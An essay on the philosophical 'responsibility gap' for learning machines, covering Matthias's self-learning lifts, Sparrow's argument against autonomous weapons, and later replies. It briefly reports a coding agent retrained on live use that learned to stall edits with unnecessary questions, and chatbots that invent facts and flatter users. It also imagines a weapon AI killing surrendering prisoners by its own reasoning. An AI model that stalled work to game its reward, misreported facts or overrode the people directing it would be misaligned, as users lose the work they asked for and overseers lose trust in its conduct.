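# The responsibility gap: can anyone be blamed for what learning machines do?

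## Matthias's argument that no one controls a learning machine

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does something that a human would be responsible for doing, but no one is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias named the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and illustrated it with the lifts of an office tower, which run on software that learns from the building's traffic. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, and his absence costs a good deal of money. No programmer wrote an instruction to ignore his call, and nobody in the building gave one. Matthias concluded that in such cases there may be no one whom it would be just to blame.

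The paper is about what Matthias calls learning automata, machines whose rules of behaviour change through training or experience instead of coming entirely from a programmer. Three years later, Robert Sparrow used a related argument against autonomous weapons, and philosophers, lawyers and diplomats have debated both arguments since.

### What "responsible" means

The word "responsibility" covers several things. Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook, separate them with the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because her stumble helped bring about the deaths. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be culpable, meaning that she would deserve blame for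 a wrong. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Hers include checking the tubes for cracks, even on days when nothing breaks. Legal liability is a duty to pay or undergo punishment, and people can have it without having done anything blameworthy.

The dispute is mainly about culpability and partly about answerability, which means owing others an explanation of one's reasons. Matthias mentions both at the outset. On this account, a responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is a proper target of what the philosopher Peter Strawson in 1962 called reactive attitudes, the feelings such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to how others treat them. Nobody in the debate denies that people help to cause what these machines do by building them, or that engineers have duties of care.

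Philosophers usually hold that a person is culpable only for what they could suitably control (the control condition) and knew or should have known about (the knowledge condition). A driver who runs a red light because she has never heard of the rule is still culpable, since drivers have a duty to know it. Matthias treats knowledge as part of control, so that someone controls an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can use them to choose among alternatives.

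For a long time the literature had no exact definition of a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the field, quotes one from Johannes Himmelreich and thinks it plausible that it was the first to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A responsibility gap exists if and only if:

1. a merely minimal agent (one that can act but cannot bear moral responsibility) does something;
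2. no one is responsible for it; and
3. had a human done it, that human would be responsible.

The first condition excludes harm caused by lightning, which is not even a minimal agent. The owner of a barn burnt by lightning may want someone to blame, but few people think that morality has failed when there is no culprit. A responsibility gap also differs from a case in which the culprit is merely unknown. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand, but that person left long ago.

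The problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a harm, is harder to separate from a gap. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had left out lights that would have helped the captain. Lauwaert and Oimann think several people were culpable and the difficulty is working out how culpable each was. Yet Da Silva reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry as a leading example of a gap, because the blame the individuals deserve seems to add up to less than the disaster calls for. The disagreement depends on how a gap is defined. If it is any shortfall in the total blame, the ferry may be an example. It is not one under Himmelreich's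 second condition, and Matthias makes the stricter claim that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions".

### The argument, premise by premise

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. An operating manual sets out what a device will do in normal use, so the operator can control it through her own decisions. When she switches it on, she takes over control from the maker, and therefore responsibility. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, which is people's shared understanding of how candles behave. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame returns to the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode.

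The argument then runs as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they could suitably control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control while it runs as the manual describes, and the maker answers for defects that make it depart from the manual.
3. A learning automaton changes its own rules as it runs, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot foresee. No manual can set out what it will do, so the maker has no control to hand over and the operator receives none.
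4. Often no human can supervise the running machine and correct it.
5. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which no one has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler machines with fixed programs cannot do the same work.
7. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap that its traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

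Matthias's argument depends mainly on the claim that learning breaks the transfer of control, which he supports with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line in a language such as C can inspect, explain and correct each statement, so every error is the programmer's own. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, no longer dictates the order of the steps but can still read a faulty rule and fix it. The trainer of a neural network cannot do even that, because the network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of facts. The trainer can only feed it test cases and watch the output.

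Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, removes the boundary between training and use. The designer also has to permit errors as part of the method, because a lift controller, for example, cannot find good ways of sending out its lifts without trying bad ones. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the programs, so the designer does not even write the code. Autonomous agents such as web crawlers and space vehicles act where their makers cannot see them, and may have gone wrong long before anyone finds out.

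The designer of a neural network can no longer read and predict what the machine will do, while the designer of an agent that operates at a distance can no longer intervene. But at each of these steps the designer still chooses the machine's goal, which actions it can take and when to release it, and Matthias says little about those choices.

Matthias describes two kinds of obstacle to supervision. Sometimes the machine has information that its operator lacks, as with radar-based flight control. Sometimes it works too fast and with too many variables, as with sixteen lifts serving ninety floors, or the computer that controls a nuclear power station. Matthias also claims that society will not give up such machines, and thinks most citizens would not agree to do without planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. The paper gives no evidence about what citizens would accept,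 but the argument requires little, because this premise affects only how pressing the problem is. If the rest of the argument is sound, a society that used just one learning machine would already be exposed to the gap.

### Who could have helped the executive?

Matthias does not explain why the lifts ignored the call, but another passage in the paper suggests how it could happen. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the lifts learn to wait there when idle. When the conference ends, the software has to find a new pattern by trial and error, and it might try leaving the 34th floor almost unserved.

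The maker knew that the software makes mistakes as it learns, and perhaps that it tends in the long run towards the shortest total waiting time, which mathematicians can sometimes prove. The maker did not know that this call on this day would go unanswered. From this Matthias infers that the maker could not have "predicted or averted" the outcome. But the maker could have averted it without predicting it. An engineer who aims only at a low total waiting time knows that the total can be low even when one person waits very long. A fixed rule outside the learning part, sending the nearest lift to any call older than five minutes, would have brought the executive down.

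The operator, presumably the building's owner, knew less. If the manual included a warning that the lifts learn and sometimes misjudge, the owner could decide whether to install them and whether to have someone watch for complaints. Without such a warning, the owner had no reason to take precautions. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might then be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. This is a large concession, because the maker controlled both whether to warn and whether to limit the machine, and failing to do either could make the maker culpable for the lost half hour.

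But suppose the maker warned everyone and built in every sensible limit, and the lifts still stranded the executive in some odd way. A human lift attendant who ignored a ringing bell for half an hour would be culpable. Here the machine did the same, and no one is culpable. This case meets all three of Himmelreich's conditions, so the lift can produce a real gap, though only after its maker has done everything one could reasonably ask.

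Matthias's other examples fit the definition less consistently. In one, a Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how hard each stretch was to cross. It later drives into a hole. Suppose the ground had looked safe. A human driver with the same pictures would have made an honest mistake, so the third condition fails. Matthias describes almost the same loss in a case that involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. Some accidents were no one's fault long before machines could learn, and it is not obvious why the learning rover's accident should be treated differently.

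Much the same is true of a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms, which cause patients distress and expense. A pathologist who was cautious in the same way would not be to blame for every false alarm. A human expert cannot check each result, because the program is meant for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Matthias himself says that society as a whole has decided to use this risky technology because the benefits outweigh the risks.

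The robot dog is a better example. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a toy dog Sony had sold since 1999. It learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child and injures him. A person who ran around a flat with a small child in it would be careless, but surely so would a company that let a toy choose its own speed around children and never thought of collisions.

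### Driving with a known risk

The replies to the lift and the dog assume that someone can be culpable for what a machine does while they do not control it. Lauwaert and Oimann argue for this directly. In their example, a man with epilepsy knows he could have a seizure at the wheel but decides to drive anyway. A few minutes later he has one, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. Lauwaert and Oimann hold him responsible even though he has no control at the moment of the collision, because he chose to drive, knew the danger and was able to weigh it against his wish to drive.

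They then apply this to the user of a self-driving car. The user cannot tell whether the car will hit someone, let alone when or where. But such a car can have only a limited range of accidents, and hitting a cyclist is plainly one of them, so a user who did not know this could happen should have known.

Matthias anticipated a similar objection. He grants in a footnote that people can know statistically how a learning machine behaves, for example that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. The case of the epileptic driver counts against this, because he too has only a rough probability to go on, and it is enough to make his decision to drive culpable. A defender of the control condition could answer that the driver did control whether to take the risk. That is a fair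 defence of the condition, but it does not rescue Matthias's argument, because the makers and users of learning machines also control whether to take the risk.

Most people would hesitate to blame the driver if he had gone ten years without a seizure, took his medicine and had his doctor's approval, even though the seizure and the injury would be the same. Knowing about a risk cannot be enough to make someone culpable, or every careful motorist would be culpable for every accident. The driver in the original example was at fault because he endangered others without a good enough reason. Lauwaert and Oimann write that people who take a risk may be punished if the harm occurs, but need not be. On a stricter view, someone who takes a reasonable risk with proper care owes the victim an explanation and perhaps an apology, but does not deserve blame. A clinic that uses the cancer program because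 it has no pathologist is probably in that position.

Lauwaert and Oimann also concede that their reply covers only harms that people foresaw or should have foreseen. There may still be a responsibility gap for unforeseeable harms. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. The staff of a toy company may not foresee that a robot dog will start galloping to save its battery and knock over a child in the hallway, but anyone could foresee that it might bump into a child. For culpability, the broader description seems right, because the same precautions, such as a speed limit and soft edges, guard against collisions whatever their cause. Legal responsibility for a machine's failure similarly depends on whether people could foresee the risk and what precautions they took, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

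### Which features today's AI agents share

Matthias's lift learned while in use, but most current AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, do so only partly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Users' conversations do not alter the weights, and changes arrive in separate new versions. A company that sells a frozen model therefore cannot use the lift company's best excuse, that the system changed after delivery, because it has had the chance to test the same weights its customers use. It can still say that it could not read the weights, which are as hard to read as they were in 2004 and far more numerous.

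Agents whose weights are fixed can still learn in use. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash long runs of tasks and let software revise its instructions and notes, but not its weights. In one run, the first requests lacked details that the agent had to ask the user for. Later requests were complete, and needless questions counted against it. Under a method that rewrites one shared set of instructions, success on the incomplete requests rose by 15.5 percentage points during the first fifty tasks, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained fifty tasks later. An operator who had watched the agent learn to ask would have been wrong to rely on it to keep asking. Matthias's point that the surroundings shape the machine therefore also holds for agents with frozen weights.

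Instructions and notes, however, are text. An operator can read them, delete a bad entry or restore last week's version, so they are more like the rules of an expert system than the weights of a neural network. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Some of the opacity remains, because the text does not determine how the model will act on it.

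Matthias held that useful machines must learn as they work, so it also matters how much agents gain from each way of learning. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the two on 109 tasks with a small open model. Giving the model records of its earlier attempts to read raised its average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Updating its weights as well raised this to 51.6%. If larger models behave the same way, machines do need to learn in use, as Matthias said, but most of the benefit comes from records that people can inspect.

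Mirtaheri and colleagues note that developers apply reinforcement learning mainly before release, but that some recent systems continue it afterwards, so their weights change while they are in use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on what users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day, a practice it calls unusual. It also retrains its coding agent on live use. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, a new version of the agent appears every five hours, and the agent learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. This is the kind of error by exploration that Matthias described. Cursor's engineers could not have predicted the habit, but they caught it through monitoring and changed the reward that had encouraged it, though only after some users had encountered it.

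Recent writers who apply the 2004 argument to these systems often claim less than Matthias did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an AI agent, which makes it hard to blame one individual. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), on people who turn to chatbots for advice, observes that no single actor controls a particular answer. Both claims are true, but they would also be true of the ferry, and the epileptic driver could be blamed without having anything like complete control. *Irresponsible Counselors* also lists ways such chatbots go wrong, including making up facts and flattering the user. These failings are now so familiar that a company selling a chatbot for advice can hardly call them unforeseeable. A general-purpose agent, with many tools and no fixed task, is a harder case than a chatbot or a lift, because its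 maker cannot easily list the kinds of harm it might do.

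## Sparrow's argument about killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers a machine that does something terrible on purpose, unlike Matthias's lifts, which stranded the executive by accident. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, knows the consequences and has reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for robots recently destroyed by the enemy. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a machine does it.

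His reasoning has six steps:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if it is typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers are not responsible for its choices.
3. Neither is the officer who sent it into battle.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because no one can punish it.
5. So no one is responsible for the deaths that such a weapon causes.
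6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

### Why someone must be responsible

The first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that covers how armies may fight. Sparrow bases it mainly on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them and why. The premise also has a practical basis, because if no one can identify the people behind war crimes, no court can prosecute them, and armies will behave worse. Sparrow accepts that every war includes some accidental deaths for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that by their nature usually cause such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody decides who will step on them.

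These reasons call for different kinds of responsibility. Relatives who want to know why someone died need someone answerable, while a war crimes court needs someone culpable. An officer could honestly explain to the relatives why she used a weapon and still not deserve punishment for what it did. Sparrow uses "responsible" for both, but he rules out the programmer, the officer and the machine mostly because it would be unfair or pointless to blame or punish them.

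### Programmer, officer, machine

Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible, but he gives two reasons for excusing careful ones. First, they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. Second, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

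People excuse the parents of a grown-up burglar largely because the burglar is an adult who can take the blame. Sparrow's machine cannot, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Negligence may also be more common than he suggests. In a note, he says the aircraft's "reasons" might come from a calculation that weighs goals such as preserving friendly forces and damaging enemy morale. A team that gave a bomber those goals without an effective rule against killing people who surrender would surely be negligent, much like a company that sells lifts with no limit on waiting times.

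Armies generally prefer to say that the officer who orders an attack accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow agrees in the case of long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who orders the firing is responsible for the people they hit. The same rule would cover autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But people call these weapons smart because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do, so unpredictability can't be what makes them autonomous. Sparrow thinks they are autonomous because they choose targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it, and past some point it becomes unfair to blame her for it.

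Matthias thinks control fails because no one can foresee and correct what a learning machine does. Sparrow's argument differs mainly in that even a very reliable weapon could create a gap, because its decisions would not be the officer's. Sparrow admits that it remains "somewhat mysterious" in what sense such a machine could disobey.

Sparrow also argues against holding the machine itself responsible. To hold someone responsible is, on his account, to regard them as a fit object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it did suffer in that way, and another machine turned out to have dropped the bomb, the punishers would have seriously wronged the robot and would owe it recompense. Such a robot would be a person,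 and sending it to die instead of a human soldier would gain nothing. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, but his argument requires only that none will in the foreseeable future.

Courts fine companies, even though companies cannot suffer. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply on Sparrow's behalf that such fines work only because they take money from people. Even so, suffering is probably the wrong test. Sparrow concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform an offender may not require suffering, and many animals suffer but are not culpable, because they do not understand why an act is wrong. Sparrow himself relies on this kind of understanding when he discusses children.

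### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to the child soldiers who fought in Angola and Liberia. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, which the commander does not control. But children cannot grasp the full moral meaning of killing, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, so the difficulty is not unreliability.

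Sparrow infers that there is a category between tools and moral agents. A shell has no autonomy, and whoever fires it is responsible for what it does. A normal adult is responsible for his own actions. Beings in the middle category have goals that are sufficiently their own that it is hard to attribute their actions to anyone else, but they lack the moral capacities that culpability requires. Sparrow finds it easy to imagine machines entering this category and hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents. An army could still hold the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing her for something she did not control. That would be an injustice to her, while holding no one responsible would be an injustice to the victims.

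Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the example of child soldiers proves the opposite of Sparrow's conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted unjust killings, which might distort people's judgement, so they add a case with an innocent task. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and lets her drive alone is negligent and responsible for what happens, even if she is nearly good enough to pass her test.

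Simpson and Müller accept that the middle region exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, they say, no one was fully responsible for it. But the parents had not armed their sons or sent them to do anything. An army that launches an autonomous weapon has done both, so its position is much closer to Kony's.

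Even when an adult chooses freely, his superiors can still share the blame. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He later took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and shot her parents and little sister. Schieman holds Green culpable, along with the superiors who left him on duty, because commanders are responsible for what they should have known. This counts against Sparrow's claim that no one else can be responsible when an agent acts autonomously, a claim Sparrow himself calls an oversimplification in a note.

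### Weapons that are reliable enough

Kony was at fault, and so were Green's superiors, because they armed people they knew, or should have known, were unfit. But a careful army might test a weapon for years and find it less dangerous to civilians than its own soldiers are. To deal with this case, Simpson and Müller turn to ordinary engineering. A bridge has a required level of reliability, which they call its tolerance level. It might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But suppose the bridge is sound, and rain of a kind expected once in 300 years brings it down and kills people. Their deaths are no one's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

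Their other example is the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose the moral standard allows it to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000. A single patient's hallucinations can't show whether the drug meets that standard. The company is responsible for the harm, because it knowingly sells a product that can cause it, and it may owe the patient compensation. But if the drug meets the standard, the company is not blameworthy, because no one deserves blame for failing to do more than morality requires. "Blameworthy" here means "culpable", while "responsible" means something weaker.

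If morality permits the use of a robot that kills one civilian for every 100 combatants, no one is culpable for those civilians' deaths. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame but deny that it makes the weapon wrong. They say the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

Using killer robots may seem unfair, because they keep one side's soldiers safe while the other side's civilians face a new danger they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller test this by comparing several ways of protecting 20 million people, a comparison partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman.

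| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes the danger to a million people five times as great for the sake of everyone else. G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but robots cannot provide it, since they remove all danger to their own side's soldiers. Simpson and Müller think that robots can resemble G if they put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. Some weapons might meet both conditions in the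 air, under water or against armoured vehicles in places with few civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore want governments to regulate such weapons rather than ban them.

The comparison assumes that the war would happen with or without the robots. Civilians benefit from the robots only if they would otherwise have been attacked by human soldiers, and a government that doesn't have to risk its own troops may start wars it would otherwise have avoided. Simpson and Müller call this a serious objection and leave it open. It would be a reason to ban the weapons even if someone were culpable for every death, so it gives little support to Sparrow's argument.

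Their reply to that argument is strong. Sparrow's first premise rules out only weapons whose killings typically leave no one responsible. If a robot kills 100 combatants for every civilian, nearly all its victims are people the officer sent it to kill, and she can hardly deny responsibility for those deaths. The civilian deaths are then much like the accidents Sparrow already tolerates.

### Accepting blame in advance

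Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse autonomous weapons, but they think Sparrow overlooked a way to close the gap. A senior person, such as a president or general, would publicly accept responsibility for whatever the robots do before anyone deploys them. They call this a "blank check". She would be responsible for a killing even if she had no causal link to it. They compare her to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but think that her free and informed consent makes it fair. A leader who had to sign would have a strong reason to make sure the robots behaved, and nobody should deploy them unless a leader is willing to sign.

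Consent can make it fair to impose a burden on someone, but it does not make them deserve blame. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan cannot fairly complain when the bank asks for the money. But a mother who promises to serve any prison sentence her son receives is not guilty of robbery if he robs a shop. Likewise, if the general signed knowing that the robots might well massacre prisoners, she is culpable for sending them, and would be even if she had signed nothing. If she had good evidence that they were safe, signing gives her a duty to explain what happened and perhaps to pay or resign, but she has done nothing to deserve blame. The proposal therefore usefully makes her liable and answerable, but it does not make her culpable.

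### Human approval and Sparrow's later view

Sparrow did not mean his argument to condemn the cruise missiles and torpedoes of 2007, which he likened to other long-range weapons. He also conceded that the problem would not arise for some time if a human approved every attack. In 2002 the manager of Future Combat Systems, a United States Army project to build robotic forces, assured him that a human would. But Sparrow expected armies to abandon this rule because combat would become too fast for human decisions and enemies would jam or attack the communication links. Once one country had weapons that worked without approval, every other country would have a powerful incentive to follow. Even human approval might not settle who is responsible if a pilot fires because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile.

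The forecast has begun to come true. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with drones that their operators could not control. The drones were trained to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path, exploded near people running for shelter and killed three of them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Yet it is not an example of Sparrow's gap, because a drone that flies off course is like a stray shell, and people chose both to launch it and to make fuel canisters its target. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. Wood (2024) argues more generally that with almost any "autonomous" weapon, some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy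 it and for what follows.

Sparrow's argument still has force for a weapon that no one has yet built, one that has its own goals and murders prisoners even though careful people had good reason to trust it. No one would be culpable for those murders. The officer who sent the weapon could tell the prisoners' relatives why she sent it, but not why it killed these men, and Sparrow is right that the relatives would be missing something important. If such cases were rare, though, they would not show that using the weapon was wrong.

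Sparrow has since changed his emphasis. In *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect* (2016), from Ethics & International Affairs, he explained that his earlier work concerned cases in which the machine itself might be said to do the killing. He had become more interested in weapons closer to being used, where it still makes sense to say that the commander killed people with a weapon. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he suspects that the responsibility argument depends on a more demanding kind of autonomy than these weapons have. He still supports a ban, but now because sending a robot to kill people expresses disrespect for their humanity. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons do not really differ in this regard from those that armies already accept. Sparrow grants that what counts as disrespect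 is partly a matter of convention, and that his objection will eventually lapse if people get used to robots that kill.

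## One gap, four gaps or none

Sparrow used the word "responsible" both for owing an explanation and for deserving blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that such broad use of the word has hidden at least four problems. These problems have different causes, they say, and some arise even with machines that do not learn. Other philosophers deny that there is any gap, or accept that there is one but doubt that it matters.

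### Four kinds of gap

A gap in culpability can arise when a partly automated car crashes. The driver relies on the car maker's system, which contains digital systems from a second company and machine learning from a third. The machine learning was improved with data from other people's driving. Government agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. The crash was avoidable, but no single person could have predicted or prevented it, so each has a legitimate excuse. Learning makes such cases more common because it makes the car less predictable and harder to understand. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before learning machines did, through the problem of many hands.

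Their term for answerability is "moral accountability". People practise it when they tell a friend why they were late or why they turned down a job. The friend need not be accusing them, because giving reasons also builds trust and makes people think about how their actions affect others. A doctor who uses a deep-learning program for diagnosis may be unable to give her patient reasons, because neither she nor, to a large extent, the program's designers can explain how it reached its result. Sometimes a company does understand its program but keeps the workings secret from competitors.

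Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their definition of public accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration: an official must explain and justify her conduct to a forum that can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. Case managers who met citizens in person used to have wide discretion. Computer systems have moved much of it to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data, and many of these people work for private firms. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Agencies also pass data to one another, so a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may not know whom to ask.

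Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain shared goals and prevent harm. A gap opens when people do not see this duty or cannot fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it is not her job to limit their effects on privacy, well-being or political freedom. Soldiers with a new AI weapon, by contrast, may know that they must obey international law but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

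Not all of these are responsibility gaps in Himmelreich's sense, which requires that no one is responsible. The manager has her duty whether or not she recognizes it. If her product harms someone, she may be culpable for ignoring that duty, like the driver who never learned about red lights. A contractor who refuses to explain a failure still owes an explanation. Only the crash is clearly a case where people would expect to find a culprit and there is none.

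Herman Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What Responsibility Gaps Are and What They Should Be*, thinks the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes splitting it into metaphysical gaps, where no one is responsible, and epistemic gaps, where it is hard to find out who is. Better records might close an epistemic gap by showing, for example, which agency entered the wrong data in the citizen's file, but they would not close a metaphysical gap, such as a crash that was nobody's fault.

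### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accuse earlier writers of three mistakes. They class Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists", who treat the gap as new and impossible to close. "Deflationists" think it is neither new nor a problem, and Simpson and Müller offer the most careful version of this view. "Solutionists" expect a single technical or legal device to deal with it.

They disagree with Simpson and Müller less than the label suggests, because they agree that some gaps in culpability are unavoidable and acceptable. They object to Simpson and Müller's standard of safety, which is that robots should fail as rarely as technology allows. That standard seems to make engineers the judges of their own work. Engineers might honestly conclude that no one is to blame for an accident because they did everything their profession expects, while a well-informed outsider would expect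 more. For a similar reason, courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions. This is a good argument about who should set the standard. But if a legislature set it after public debate, and a robot's makers met it, Simpson and Müller's conclusion that no one is culpable would still follow.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's technical solution is explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings people can inspect and understand. An explanation does not guarantee a culprit, because a few experts might be able to reconstruct a failure months later even though nobody could have predicted it. Culpability does not always require an explanation either, since a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for the civilians it kills. Legal solutions, such as compensation without fault, get money to victims but may do little to prevent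 the next accident. A rich company can pay and carry on, and liability law does not cover risky behaviour that has not yet caused provable harm.

Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It applies to the whole system, including the people and organisations around the machine, and it has two conditions:

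1. Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
2. Tracing: for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows what it can and cannot do. That person also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

The usual idea of control is causal, so the person in control of a test car is the one who could have braked. In the case of a fatal crash in Arizona, for example, tracking brings in not only the operator in the car but also Uber, which chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and the state authorities that wanted to attract such companies. Tracing is meant to prevent cases where managers understand the dangers but do not care, while drivers care but lack the skill to avoid them.

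Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede in a note that learning systems able to reprogram themselves may fail the tracking condition. These are the machines that worried Matthias. The proposal gives a reason not to use them, which Matthias described as one of society's two options and expected society to reject.

Da Silva objects that closing the other three gaps would leave the gap in blame open. The tracing condition ensures that someone understands the machine and accepts her role, so she cannot plead ignorance if she was careless. But if she took every reasonable precaution and the machine still did something terrible, her knowledge makes her a good person to question without making her culpable. Meaningful human control should therefore make gaps in culpability rarer but not eliminate them.

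### Tigard's flexible practices

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) argues that technology has not opened a responsibility gap. Tigard disagrees both with pessimists who want to restrict AI because of the gap and with optimists who hope to bridge it.

The argument starts from Strawson's idea that responsibility is based on how people respond to one another. The philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker later distinguished several such responses. People can attribute an action to someone's character, demand her reasons for it, or blame her. They also respond differently to a toddler, a colleague and a stranger. Tigard infers that responsibility is a "dynamic and flexible process" that can include new technological entities. Even if blaming a machine makes no sense, some other response may, so some form of responsibility can remain without culpability.

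In the case of Matthias's lifts, this could mean attributing the half-hour wait to behaviour the software had learned, searching its records for the cause, and retraining it. The building's owner should do all three. Whether that amounts to holding the lifts responsible, rather than repairing them, depends on what responsibility is.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. Sparrow assumes that it does, and that others may hold a person responsible because she has certain capacities, such as control. Followers of Strawson reverse the order, so that the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no author who puts the practice first and also believes in a responsibility gap, and they report that the two camps hardly engage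 with each other's work.

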